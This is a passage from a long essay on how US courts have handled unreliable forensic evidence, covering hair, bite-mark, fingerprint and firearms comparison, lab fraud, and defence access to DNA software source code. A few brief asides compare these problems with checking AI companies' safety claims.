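The Justice Department promised not to raise procedural objections when affected federal prisoners sought new trials, but examiners had given most of the testimony in state courts, where that promise did not apply. The Marshall Project (2023) reported on a Florida prisoner named Murray, who had been through four trials. He argued that he was still in prison mainly because of an FBI examiner's opinion about a pubic hair.

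### Bite marks had even less behind them

A dentist who matches a bite mark to a suspect assumes that people's front teeth are distinctive enough to identify them, that skin records the distinctive details, and that the dentist can read those details reliably. Skin stretches, swells and heals, so the second assumption is doubtful even if the first is true. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, published a draft review of the research in 2022 and finalised it in 2023 with minor changes. Forensic Resources quotes the review's conclusion that all three assumptions lack support.

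Dentists testified about bite marks with great confidence. One told the jury in Ray Krone's Arizona murder trial that "that tooth caused that injury", but DNA evidence later exonerated Krone. In 1998 and again in 2002, the Mississippi Supreme Court rejected Kennedy Brewer's challenges to the bite-mark testimony against him. DNA evidence also exonerated Brewer.

The Texas Forensic Science Commission is a standing body that can examine a forensic method without waiting for a judge to rule on it. The Innocence Project complained to it about the case of Steven Chaney, who was convicted of murder in 1987 after a dentist gave odds of a million to one that a bite mark was his. In February 2016 the commission recommended that courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until research had validated them. By then, two forensic dentists, Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty, had shown photographs of 100 injuries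 to nearly 40 certified examiners. The examiners were asked whether there was enough evidence to judge if each injury was a human bite, and they agreed unanimously on only four. Judges didn't have to follow the recommendation, but the commission had considered the method itself, which the Mississippi court had not done in any defendant's appeal.

### The trials of people later proved innocent

Garrett and Neufeld read the transcripts of 137 trials in which forensic analysts testified for the prosecution against defendants whom DNA later exonerated. Neufeld had been one of Castro's lawyers and co-founded the Innocence Project, so he was not a neutral reader, but he and Garrett put the transcripts online for others to check. They called testimony invalid if its conclusions misstated the data or had no data behind them. Analysts gave invalid testimony in 82 of the trials, or 60 percent.

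| Type of evidence | Trials | Trials with invalid testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Blood groups | 100 | 57 |
| Hair comparison | 65 | 25 |
| Fingerprints | 13 | 1 |
| DNA | 11 | 3 |
| Bite marks | 6 | 4 |

Some trials involved more than one type. The hair figure is 38 percent, compared with the FBI's 96 percent, partly because Garrett and Neufeld included trials in which the hair evidence didn't help the prosecution, and because they treated "consistent with" as valid.

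An analyst could give invalid testimony even when the laboratory method was sound. In Gary Dotson's rape trial, the analyst said that the semen came from a man with type B blood, like Dotson and 11 percent of white people. But the victim also had type B blood, and her own fluids could have produced the result, so 100 percent of men could have been the source.

Defence experts testified in only 19 of the trials, and defence lawyers "rarely" cross-examined analysts about the invalid claims, though Garrett and Neufeld don't give a count. We can't use the sample to estimate how often challenges succeed, because it includes only innocent people whom juries convicted and so leaves out anyone acquitted after an expert discredited the evidence. The study covers mostly rape trials from the 1980s, and Garrett and Neufeld don't claim that the invalid testimony caused the convictions.

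A few of the trials are more troubling because somebody did challenge the testimony. Jerry Watkins's blood group should have ruled him out, but an Indiana analyst suggested that bacteria had distorted the test. His lawyer asked whether she had grown any cultures to check, and she said her laboratory didn't do that. In West Virginia, an expert paid $100 testified for Gerald Davis that the semen certainly wasn't Davis's. The state's analyst, Fred Zain, also blamed bacteria. Both juries convicted, and West Virginia's highest court found no injustice in Davis's case. Lifecodes offered a similar excuse in *Castro*, but the defence in that case had the time and the experts to refute it.

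### Money, precedent and guilty pleas

Most defendants in serious cases can't pay for an expert. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state must provide a psychiatrist to a poor defendant whose sanity will be a significant issue at trial. The Court didn't settle when poor defendants are entitled to other kinds of experts, and in another case that year it upheld a refusal to provide fingerprint and ballistics experts to a defendant who hadn't explained in detail why he needed them. A lawyer may need an expert to write that explanation. Garrett and Neufeld found that courts frequently refuse to pay for defense experts even when forensic evidence is central to the case.

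Anthony Ray Hinton's case shows how much a little money for a defense expert can matter. Alabama prosecuted him for two murders based on testimony that six bullets came from his mother's revolver. The judge approved $1,000 for an expert. Hinton's lawyer wrongly believed that this was the legal maximum, and the only person he could find at that price was an engineer with one eye who had trouble using the microscope. The prosecutor ridiculed the engineer, and Hinton went to death row. Three better-qualified experts later testified that they couldn't match the bullets to the gun. In *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), the Supreme Court faulted the lawyer for not knowing that he could ask for more money, but made clear that hiring a weak expert wouldn't have been enough to win the appeal. Hinton left prison in 2015, after nearly 30 years.

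Judges could also rely on earlier rulings. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court accepted bite-mark evidence from an unusually clear wound on a victim's nose, although the prosecution's experts acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people by their bites. Later courts cited the decision in cases where the marks were much less clear. A defendant who challenged the method then had to persuade a trial judge to depart from a line of precedent, and the judge could instead leave the question to the jury. When Glen Woodall's lawyer objected to a false statistic from Zain, the judge replied, "That's something the jury will have to determine."

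Cases usually end without a jury trial. Garrett and Neufeld cite figures showing that 68 percent of murder convictions and 84 percent of felony rape convictions come from plea bargains. A defendant who hears that the FBI has matched his hair may reasonably take a plea deal, and then nobody cross-examines the examiner. A right to contest AI safety claims could similarly go unused if it depended on someone with little money deciding that a particular challenge was worth the cost.

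These obstacles explain a good deal, but I doubt that better-funded cross-examination alone would have ended hair comparison quickly.

Before DNA testing, a defence expert could say that nobody knew how common a match was, but couldn't show that a particular match was wrong. The public defenders' most effective evidence came from DNA testing, a better test that they could run on the same hairs.

### The chemist who skipped the tests

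In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that prosecutors couldn't prove a substance was cocaine with a laboratory certificate alone, because the defendant had a right to question the analyst. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that this would help expose fraudulent and incompetent analysts, though he allowed that there might be better ways to check a test. He also cited Garrett and Neufeld as finding that invalid testimony had contributed to 60 percent of the convictions they studied, but they had explicitly declined to make that causal claim.

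The state laboratory in Boston that tested Luis Melendez-Diaz's cocaine also employed Annie Dookhan, a chemist who worked there from 2003 to 2012. She identified many samples just by looking at them, and sometimes added drugs to a sample so that a second test would match her result. The ruling let defendants cross-examine her for three years, but they didn't catch her. In June 2011, her colleagues noticed that she had taken 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out, and she forged initials in the logbook to cover this up. She confessed when the state police questioned her in 2012. In 2017, the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases.

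A defence lawyer probably could not have exposed her by asking questions, because she would have said that she had run the test. Even retesting the drugs might not have helped much, because most of what police submit as cocaine is cocaine. If her guesses were right 95 percent of the time, 19 out of 20 defendants who paid for a retest would have found nothing wrong, and the twentieth might have assumed she had made an honest mistake. Her employer could have compared her results with the instruments' records, or asked how she got through so many more samples than anyone else. An AI company's staff could likewise report a safety test that they never properly ran, and an outsider would need the logs to find out.

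Colleagues also caught Sonja Farak, a chemist at the state's Amherst laboratory, when samples went missing in January 2013. She had been taking drugs from the laboratory and using them. Prosecutors suggested that this had gone on for only a few months, which would have limited the number of tainted cases. Luke Ryan, a defence lawyer, kept asking to inspect the papers that police had seized from her car, but the attorney general's office resisted. When he saw them in 2014, he found therapy worksheets showing that she had been using drugs at work long before the period prosecutors had suggested.

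## What happened when fingerprint and firearm examiners were asked for error rates

Courts sent people to prison using evidence from hair and bite-mark comparison, although nobody had measured either method's error rate. When defence lawyers asked fingerprint examiners for their error rate, the examiners said it was zero.

### The claim of a zero error rate

American courts had accepted fingerprints since 1911, long before the Supreme Court told judges in *Daubert* to consider a method's error rate. The first major challenge under the new rule was *United States v. Mitchell*, in Philadelphia. Prosecutors said Byron Mitchell had driven the getaway car in a 1991 armoured-car robbery, and their evidence included two partial prints from the car. At a hearing in 1999, the FBI examiner Stephen Meagher testified that the method's error rate was zero. He counted mistakes by individual examiners separately.

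No test could refute this claim, because any wrong match could be blamed on the person who made it. Juries hear from examiners, so the examiners' error rate is the one they need. The FBI had also sent the prints to state laboratories before the hearing, and several couldn't match one or both of them to Mitchell. The bureau then sent those laboratories enlarged copies with the matching features marked and asked them to look again.

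The trial judge admitted the evidence, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in April 2004. The appeals judges thought the error rate was very low, though they didn't accept that it was zero. They reasoned partly that few false matches had come to light even though defendants had an enormous incentive to find them, which assumes that defendants can find them.

In January 2002, another Philadelphia judge, Louis Pollak, ruled in *United States v. Llera Plaza* that examiners could show a jury the similarities between two prints but couldn't say that they came from the same person. His reason was that nobody had properly tested the method or established its error rate. The government asked him to reconsider, and in March he allowed examiners to testify to a match.

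At the second hearing, Pollak learned that FBI examiners almost never failed their proficiency tests. A former Scotland Yard examiner testified that the tests were so easy that his own experts would have laughed at them. Pollak accepted much of this criticism, but he saw no evidence that the FBI's examiners made too many mistakes, and he didn't want to keep fingerprints out of court until better research arrived. The missing error rate had counted against the prosecution in January, but by March the defence was losing because it had no evidence that the rate was high.

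### The fingerprint from Madrid

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and shared an image of it with the FBI. The FBI's database search produced 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner declared that the print matched Mayfield's, and two more examiners confirmed the match.

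The Spanish police told the FBI in April that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its conclusion, sent an examiner to Madrid to explain it, and arrested Mayfield in May as a material witness. The court appointed an independent examiner for the defence, and he agreed with the FBI. On the same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was released the next day, and the FBI later apologised.

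Mayfield's challenge failed even though he had a lawyer, access to the print, a qualified expert and every reason to fight. His expert knew the FBI's conclusion and used the same subjective method to compare two unusually similar prints. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI's examiners had reinterpreted unclear details in the Madrid print after studying Mayfield's. The Spanish police had compared the prints independently and wanted to find the bomber, not to prove the FBI wrong.

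### What the fingerprint tests found

After the Mayfield error, an FBI review committee recommended testing examiners' accuracy. The results appeared five years later, according to the National Institute of Justice. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, they searched the FBI's database of more than 58 million people for similar prints, which is roughly how Mayfield had become a suspect.

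Examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints that they considered good enough to identify someone, a rate of about 0.15 percent. They wrongly excluded the true source in 7.5 percent of comparisons of matching prints, and 85 percent of examiners made this mistake at least once. The paper suggests that this imbalance partly reflects a culture in which examiners regard a false match as the more serious error.

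No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six errors. In the Mayfield case, the FBI's second and third examiners knew that a colleague had already declared a match.

The most recent successor study, in 2022, tested 156 examiners. According to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026), each examiner received 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs and was not told the proportions. The non-matching pairs came from the FBI's newer and larger database. Examiners declared a false match in 0.2 percent of their responses to non-matching pairs, and one participant made most of these errors. They wrongly excluded the source in 4.2 percent of their responses to matching pairs, or about 5 percent if prints they judged unusable are left out.

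These results are good, and much better than anything hair examiners could have shown. In 2016, PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method but warned that its false positive rate was probably higher than many jurors expected.

### One firearms study with three error rates

Firearm examiners compare the marks a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. They first check features shared by every gun of the same model, such as the number of grooves in the barrel. If those agree, they look under a microscope for finer marks they believe are unique to one gun. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) tells them to declare an identification when they see "sufficient agreement", and leaves them to judge how much is sufficient. They can also declare an elimination, meaning that a different gun fired the item, or call the result inconclusive.

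In Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014), *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, researchers at the Ames Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, tested how well this works. They used 25 new Ruger pistols of the same model. Each examiner received 15 sets, with three cartridge cases from one gun and a fourth to compare with them. The fourth came from the same gun in five sets and from a different gun in ten. The 218 examiners who returned their answers gave these results:

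| True source | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

The false positive rate depends on what one does with the 735 inconclusive answers in the second row:

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 / (22 + 1,421) | 1.5% |
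| Counted as an error | (22 + 735) / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Baldwin and colleagues reported the first figure. PCAST preferred the second, and David Kaye quotes its estimate of 1 in 66, with an upper confidence limit of 1 in 46. Critics who say the error rate is over 30 percent are using the third.

All three are averages over very different examiners. Five people made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Together they examined 50 non-matching sets and were wrong on 40 percent of them, while everyone else was wrong on about one in a thousand. The researchers had promised anonymity and kept names separate from scores, so a defendant cannot learn from the study which kind of examiner is testifying.

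### Whether "inconclusive" is a wrong answer

In *Abruquah v. State*, a murder case that reached Maryland's Supreme Court in 2023, lawyers and experts argued at length about how to score inconclusive answers. Defenders of the usual scoring say that an honest examiner should decline to choose when a cartridge case doesn't carry enough detail. Steven Gould, a dissenting judge, argued that the court needed to know how reliable an examiner was after declaring an identification or elimination, and that inconclusive answers didn't bear on that (quoted in The Baltimore Sun, *Md. Supreme Court imposes limits on ballistics evidence*, 2023).

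David Faigman, a law professor who testified for Abruquah, thought inconclusive answers should count as errors. Every set in the study had a right answer, and examiners knew they would lose nothing by avoiding a difficult one. Chief Justice Fader, writing for the majority in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland* (2023), found this concern persuasive. In an earlier test where every bullet matched one of the guns provided, examiners called only eight of more than 10,000 bullets inconclusive. When a match might not exist, examiners called a third or more of the non-matching sets inconclusive, so something other than the quality of the marks seemed to affect their choice.

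The Ames table supports the majority. Examiners rejected only about 2 percent of the known cartridge cases as too poorly marked to use. They were inconclusive on 1 percent of the same-gun sets and 34 percent of the different-gun sets, and poor marks can't explain most of that difference. Workplace rules explain part of it, because some participants said they weren't allowed to declare an elimination when both guns were the same model. Forty-five examiners called all ten of their different-gun sets inconclusive, which accounts for 450 of the 735 inconclusive results on those sets.

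Treating those 450 answers as mistakes seems wrong, and 34.8 percent certainly isn't the chance that an innocent person's gun will be "identified". But these examiners also couldn't make a false identification, so including them lowers the average. Excluding them raises the first figure in the table from 1.0 to about 1.3 percent.

Publishing the whole table is probably most useful. It shows, for example, that examiners in this study answered "inconclusive" about 33 times as often when the guns were different as when they were the same. A jury will probably treat "inconclusive" as neutral, when it may be evidence for the defendant. Anyone who scores AI auditors will face the same problem, since "we couldn't tell" is often an honest finding.

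Examiners gave even more inconclusive answers in a second Ames study, done with the FBI. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) recruited 173 volunteers and estimated false positive rates of 0.656 percent for bullets and 0.933 percent for cartridge cases. Examiners called 65 percent of the non-matching bullet sets inconclusive. AFTE has three grades of inconclusive, and the first means the examiner saw some agreement but not quite enough for an identification. Fader pointed out that counting these first-grade answers as false positives would raise the bullet rate to about 10 percent.

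Faigman calculated an overall error rate of 53 percent for bullets in this study and compared it to flipping a coin. The comparison is misleading because most of the "errors" were refusals to answer, and a coin would falsely match half of the non-matching bullets.

The study's results on consistency are harder to dismiss. Researchers gave examiners the same sets again without telling them, and the examiners chose the same category for non-matching bullets only 65 percent of the time. Two different examiners given the same non-matching set chose the same category 31 percent of the time. Many of these disagreements were between the three grades of inconclusive. With those grades merged, examiners repeated their earlier answers in 71 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the type of sample.

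### Volunteers and missing answers

The Ames researchers recruited examiners by email and newsletter, so all of their participants were volunteers. People who doubt their ability are presumably less likely to volunteer. Ulery and colleagues also had mostly volunteers, and explained that nobody has a list of all American fingerprint examiners from which to draw a random sample. They thought it would be ideal to slip test items into ordinary casework without telling anyone, but very hard to arrange this for physical evidence.

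Of the 284 people who enrolled in the 2014 firearms study, 66 never returned their answers. They may just have been busy, and if they were as accurate as the rest, their absence makes no difference. But if they were all as bad as the worst five who responded, the false positive rate would have been about 10 percent instead of 1 percent. The true rate is probably much closer to 1 percent, but the published data can't rule out a substantially higher one.

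In the 2022 fingerprint study, the 156 participants submitted about 91 percent of their assigned responses. They couldn't skip a difficult pair and continue, so the missing responses presumably come from people who stopped early. Responses were missing at nearly the same rate for matching and non-matching pairs, which is mildly reassuring, but this doesn't show whether the people who stopped were worse at the job.

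Supporters of firearms comparison argue that the studies overstate the real error rate, because laboratories have a second examiner check each identification. James Hamby, an examiner with nearly 50 years' experience who testified for the prosecution in *Abruquah*, made this argument. But he acknowledged that the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion, and that he had never heard of the two disagreeing in casework. Given how often examiners disagreed in the second Ames study, this suggests that the second examiner usually goes along with the first.

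### Abruquah v. State

In August 2012, police found Ivan Aguirre-Herrera shot dead in the Maryland house he shared with Kobina Abruquah. Abruquah told them about two guns he had hidden in the basement ceiling. A county firearms examiner, Scott McVeigh, testified that four bullets and a fragment had been fired from one of them, a Taurus revolver. The prosecution also had a jailhouse informant who said Abruquah had confessed.

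The trial court heard five witnesses over two hearings and received 18 reports and articles. One of the defence's experts was William Tobin, the former FBI metallurgist who had helped discredit bullet-lead matching. The judge praised the defence's "Herculean effort" but admitted the testimony.

Maryland's Supreme Court reversed this by four votes to three. The majority accepted that examiners rarely declared false matches in studies, and called this by far the most persuasive evidence in the prosecution's favour. But it wasn't convinced that the low rates would hold in casework, where samples are messier and examiners get them from the police. Results also varied by gun. In the second Ames study, examiners correctly matched 90 percent of same-gun bullet sets from Berettas but only 57 percent of those from Rugers, and there was little evidence about how well they would do with a Taurus.

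McVeigh had testified at the first hearing that the method's repeatability was "not in question". By the second hearing, the Ames researchers had measured it. He couldn't give the smallest number of matching features he had ever used to make an identification. He described his proficiency tests as straightforward and said that, as far as he knew, nobody in his laboratory had ever failed one.

Fader also noted that the best evidence against a false match would be bullets fired from other guns made in the same production run, and that a defendant almost never has access to them. Abruquah could criticise the method in general, but he had no practical way to show that another Taurus would have left the same marks.

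The court held that McVeigh could have testified that the marks on the bullets were "consistent with" Abruquah's revolver, but should not have testified without qualification that the revolver had fired them. It ordered a new trial because the unqualified testimony might have affected the verdict.

### What courts have done since

Maryland's courts have read the *Abruquah* decision narrowly. In August 2025, a Maryland appeals court allowed testimony that a single unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of evidence from two crime scenes, according to *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (Mealey's, 2025).

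A more important test involved William Thornton and James Dunbar, who were convicted of murder about seven months before *Abruquah*. The Daily Record's *Supreme Court of Maryland* (2026) recounts that an examiner had told their jury that ammunition from the crime was "fired with" a pistol carrying both men's DNA. An appeals court reversed the convictions because of *Abruquah*, but the state's Supreme Court disagreed in June 2026. In *State v. Thornton & Dunbar*, Justice Killough (2026) wrote that *Abruquah* had assessed the evidence in one case and hadn't banned unqualified identifications in general.

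A Maryland defendant therefore still has to object and make the scientific case at trial. In *State v. King*, another 2026 decision, the defence had told the trial judge that its concern was "not with the science". The court ruled that the defence had given up the challenge by saying this, since it knew about *Abruquah* and the critical studies (quoted in The Daily Record, 2026).

Oregon's Court of Appeals went further in May 2025, holding in *State v. Adams* (Egan, 2025) that the prosecution hadn't shown the AFTE method to be scientifically valid at all. It reversed Odell Adams's convictions for unlawful use of a weapon and criminal mischief. Adams was accused of a 2018 shooting outside a nightclub, and two examiners had matched cartridge cases to a Taurus gun from the house where police thought he lived. A federal judge had excluded similar evidence about the same gun in an earlier trial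 for illegal possession, which ended in acquittal, but the state trial judge admitted it.

Egan focused on how examiners decide. Each remembers the closest resemblance they have seen between items from different guns, and declares an identification if the new pair looks more alike. The method has no measure of resemblance, so two examiners who agree may have applied different standards. Egan accepted that many examiners match ammunition better than chance, but objected to presenting their judgment as science.

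This reasoning is open to question, because a subjective method could still be very accurate, and a known-answer study would show it. PCAST was willing to accept subjective methods on that basis, as it did with fingerprints.

Oregon's Department of Justice planned to ask the state's Supreme Court to review the decision, according to Trellis' *Oregon Court Ruling Questions Reliability of Gun Casing Forensics*. In another appeal that year, the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) ordered a new trial without AFTE identification evidence. The Colorado Supreme Court (2026) agreed in February to decide whether such evidence is admissible there. Canadian courts still routinely admit it without much scrutiny, according to a forthcoming article by Sara Gordon summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026).

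### How jurors respond to cautious wording and rival experts

Jurors apparently don't hear a difference between "consistent with" and "fired from", although the compromise in *Abruquah* assumes that they will. In *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) varied the examiner's conclusion in a written summary of a criminal case. The first of their two studies had 1,420 participants. Of the cautious wordings they tried, only a statement that the examiner "cannot exclude" the defendant's gun significantly reduced guilty verdicts.

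More recent research by Scurich, Faigman and Garrett tested the wording Maryland chose. Stetson University (2025) quotes the results from a judge's ruling in *State v. Kimberley*. The share of participants who voted guilty was 47.3 percent when the examiner claimed an identification, 47.6 percent when the examiner said "consistent with", and 32.7 percent when the examiner said "cannot exclude". The judge cited this research in barring the examiner in *Kimberley* from claiming an identification.

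In a case that Garrett, Tucker and Scurich describe in *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), a judge in Washington, D.C., had already limited an examiner to saying that a gun "cannot be excluded". One of the three authors had testified as an expert in the case.

Cross-examination had no effect on verdicts in the 2020 research. *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence* (Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper, 2025) found that cross-examination made jurors less certain, and that the prosecution couldn't restore their certainty by pointing out how routinely courts admit such evidence. The two results may be compatible, since jurors can become less certain without changing their verdict.

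Opposing experts seem to matter more. In Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich's *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, most participants would convict on a firearms examiner's unchallenged testimony, but significantly fewer would do so when the defence called its own expert. Some of these experts had examined the ammunition and reached a different conclusion, while others were research scientists who explained the method's weaknesses.

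*Battling to a draw* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2021) reports a similar experiment on fingerprints with 1,716 adults. It compared a defence expert who explained the general risk of error with ones who had examined the print themselves and either called it unusable or excluded the defendant as its source. As the title suggests, a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's evidence.

These are artificial trials, and fewer guilty verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, because a persuasive defence expert could lead jurors to reject a correct match. The experiments still suggest that a poor defendant is considerably worse off when a court refuses to pay for an expert, and that careful wording won't make up for it.

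### Research changed more than testimony or admission

The demand for error rates had its largest effect on research. Ulery and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured fingerprint examiners' accuracy on a large scale in over a hundred years of use. They cited court challenges and publicised mistakes as reasons for the new scrutiny, but their study came from the review that followed the Madrid error. Baldwin and colleagues were responding to the National Research Council's 2009 report, and the second Ames study was a response to PCAST. Defence lawyers had rightly been asking for error rates since the 1990s, but prosecutors had little reason to pay for the research as long as judges admitted the evidence without it.

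Testimony also changed, but unevenly. In 2007 a federal court in Georgia let a firearms examiner claim "a 100% degree of certainty". Later judges prohibited such claims, and some also prohibited the word "match". The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Firearms Testimony* describes how judges and the Justice Department softened examiners' language, with little effect on mock jurors. In April 2018, a federal judge in Maryland barred McVeigh from saying that cartridges came from a particular gun. At Abruquah's second trial, in state court that year, McVeigh said without qualification that the bullets had been fired from the Taurus.

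Courts' willingness to admit the testimony has changed least. Pollak's restriction on fingerprint testimony lasted about nine weeks, and by 2023 still only a minority of courts had seriously limited firearms testimony. *The Field of Firearms Forensics is Flawed* (Faigman, 2022) argues that the studies inspired by the national reports made matters worse, because examiners can now cite error rates of around 1 percent and sound nearly infallible.

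Continuing to admit fingerprint evidence is mostly reasonable, because the method did fairly well when researchers finally produced the evidence that challengers had asked for. Firearms examiners have a weaker case, because their low false positive rates depend on a large number of answers that nobody knows how to score.

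## How defendants got access to DNA software

American crime laboratories now use computer programs, called probabilistic genotyping software, on DNA samples that are too mixed or too faint for people to interpret by hand. A firearms examiner can at least tell a lawyer what she saw through the microscope, but a witness presenting a program's results may not know how it produced them. For years the programs' owners refused to let defence experts examine how they worked, and most judges accepted the refusal.

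### What the software does with a mixed sample

A DNA laboratory counts how many times a short stretch of DNA repeats at each of 15 or more standard places in the genome. Everyone inherits one copy of each place from each parent, so one person shows at most two counts per place. If a swab from a gun shows three counts at one place, at least two people probably left DNA on the gun, and it may be impossible to tell which counts came from the same person.

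When a swab contains DNA from two people, the software compares the explanation that the suspect and an unknown person left it with the explanation that two unknown people did. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the DNA result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second, so a ratio above 1 favours the prosecution.

In an invented example, a two-person swab shows 11, 12 and 14 repeats at one place, and each count makes up a tenth of the copies in the population. The suspect has 11 and 12. If he is one of the two people, the other must have a 14, plus a second copy that is 11, 12 or 14, which is true of 5 percent of people. If two strangers left the DNA, their four copies must include all three counts and no others, which happens about 0.36 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 5/0.36, or about 14. The program multiplies the ratios from all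 the places it examines, so six places like this would give about 7 million.

Real samples are messier because the test can miss a count that was there ("drop-out") when there is very little DNA, and stray DNA can add one that wasn't ("drop-in"). Suppose the suspect has 11 and 15, and the swab shows no 15. A program that ignored drop-out would rule him out, while one that treated drop-out as common might still implicate him. Someone has to choose the probability of drop-out and write it into the program.

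People also misread the ratio. In *United States v. Johnson*, a gun case, the ratio for one gun was 156, meaning that the result was 156 times more probable if Kevin Johnson's DNA was in the mixture than if it wasn't. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* instead says the DNA was 156 times more likely than not to include his. If the other evidence had made the odds 1,000 to 1 against his DNA being there, a ratio of 156 would have raised the probability to only about 13 percent.

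### Why the defence can't just question the analyst

The program in Johnson's case was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner's office had developed. An analyst decided how many people had contributed to a sample, and FST calculated the ratio on that assumption. A defence lawyer could ask about this decision, which matters a great deal. But a lawyer who thought a different number of people had touched the gun couldn't get FST's ratio for that number, according to a Manhattan trial judge's opinion in *People of the State of New York v. Marcus Thompson* (2019). The judge cited estimates that analysts get the number wrong more than half the time when four or more people contributed.

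Questioning the analyst about the calculation would have been useless, because the analyst hadn't written the program and nobody could redo its arithmetic by hand. There is also no correct likelihood ratio to compare the output with, since the ratio depends on the assumptions behind it. A known-answer study can still measure how often a program implicates somebody who isn't in a mixture, but it requires the program and many known mixtures, and the defence usually had neither.

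### The hidden function in New York's program

The medical examiner's office used FST in about 1,350 cases between 2011 and the start of 2017. The office refused to show defence lawyers the source code, which it called proprietary even though a public laboratory had created it.

Judge Valerie Caproni was the first to order the office to hand over the software's source code. In July 2016 she ruled in Johnson's case that the code was relevant, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports. She also issued a protective order that let the defence's experts inspect the code but barred them from sharing or discussing it.

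Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a private forensics firm, reviewed the code for the defence and found a function that no published description of FST had mentioned. At each place in the genome, the function added up how common the genetic variants found on the swab were in each of four ethnic groups. If the total reached 97 percent in any group, FST dropped that place from the calculation without telling the user.

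A place where the swab shows nearly every common count can help clear a suspect who has a rare count that the swab lacks, even though it can't do much to implicate anyone. FST threw that information away.

The laboratory's explanation came out in 2017. Soon after the laboratory started using FST in April 2011, its staff found a mathematical problem that could skew results, so they took the program offline and rewrote parts of it. They ran a "performance check" and resumed work that summer, but didn't repeat the full validation study or inform the state commission that had approved FST. Eugene Lien, a senior official at the laboratory, said it hadn't needed to inform the commission because the change didn't affect the program's methodology. The laboratory dismissed Adams's criticisms as cosmetic.

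The protective order had stopped Adams from telling other defendants' lawyers exactly what he had found. In October 2017 Caproni lifted it at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code. The laboratory didn't oppose the request, though it said it still stood behind FST. Protective orders suit disputes about a single case, but a fault in widely used software can affect hundreds of people who never learn about the hearing.

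Publication allowed outsiders to measure the function's effect. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) ran FST with the function switched on and off, using 439 mixtures of known origin from the laboratory's own validation study. The function discarded data in 104 of them, or 24 percent. The team wasn't neutral, since it included Adams and two members of the Legal Aid Society, which represents poor defendants in New York.

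They then took 40 of the affected mixtures and compared each with 700 people who hadn't contributed to it. Turning the function on changed four of these 28,000 comparisons from correctly pointing away from an innocent person to pointing towards them, and changed five the other way. By the counts in the paper's tables, FST wrongly implicated people 23 times with the function on and 23 times with it off.

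In the abstract of another version of the paper, Matthews and colleagues wrote that the function skewed results toward false inclusion. The tables don't really support this. The laboratory sorts likelihood ratios into verbal categories such as "moderate" and "strong" support, and when an innocent person's category changed, it moved in their favour 73 times and against them 43 times. But a ratio can rise without changing category, and the tables wouldn't show that.

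So the laboratory seems to have been roughly right that the function made little difference on average, but the function could still make a difference to a particular defendant. Among innocent people whose ratio was between 1/1,000 and 1,000, the category changed in 39 percent of comparisons. Johnson's ratio of 156 was in that range, while the ratio for the other gun in his case, 66 million, was far outside it. The laboratory was wrong to treat the change as an internal matter, because the commission had approved a program that worked differently from the one the laboratory went on to use.

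Judge Mark Dwyer had already excluded FST's results in 2015 and 2017, partly because scientists couldn't accept a program they weren't allowed to study. But he acknowledged that most New York trial judges disagreed with him.

### State v. Pickett

TrueAllele is a commercial DNA analysis program owned by Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. The state laboratory couldn't interpret the DNA on the revolver, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, and TrueAllele linked Pickett to the gun.

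Mark Perlin, who co-founded the company and designed the program, testified for two days at a hearing on whether a jury could hear this evidence. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code. Perlin replied that it had about 170,000 lines and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it.

Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect the code under these conditions:

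- The expert would read it on the company's computer, under supervision and on video.
- Notes had to be handwritten, and the company would keep them.
- The expert couldn't run the code or bring in a phone.
- Any breach would bring an automatic $1 million penalty.

The company later dropped its demand for the notes, but prosecutors also wanted the defence to take out $3 million of liability insurance. Adams, also the defence's expert in this case, said he didn't think any expert would accept the liability. The trial judge sided with the prosecution.

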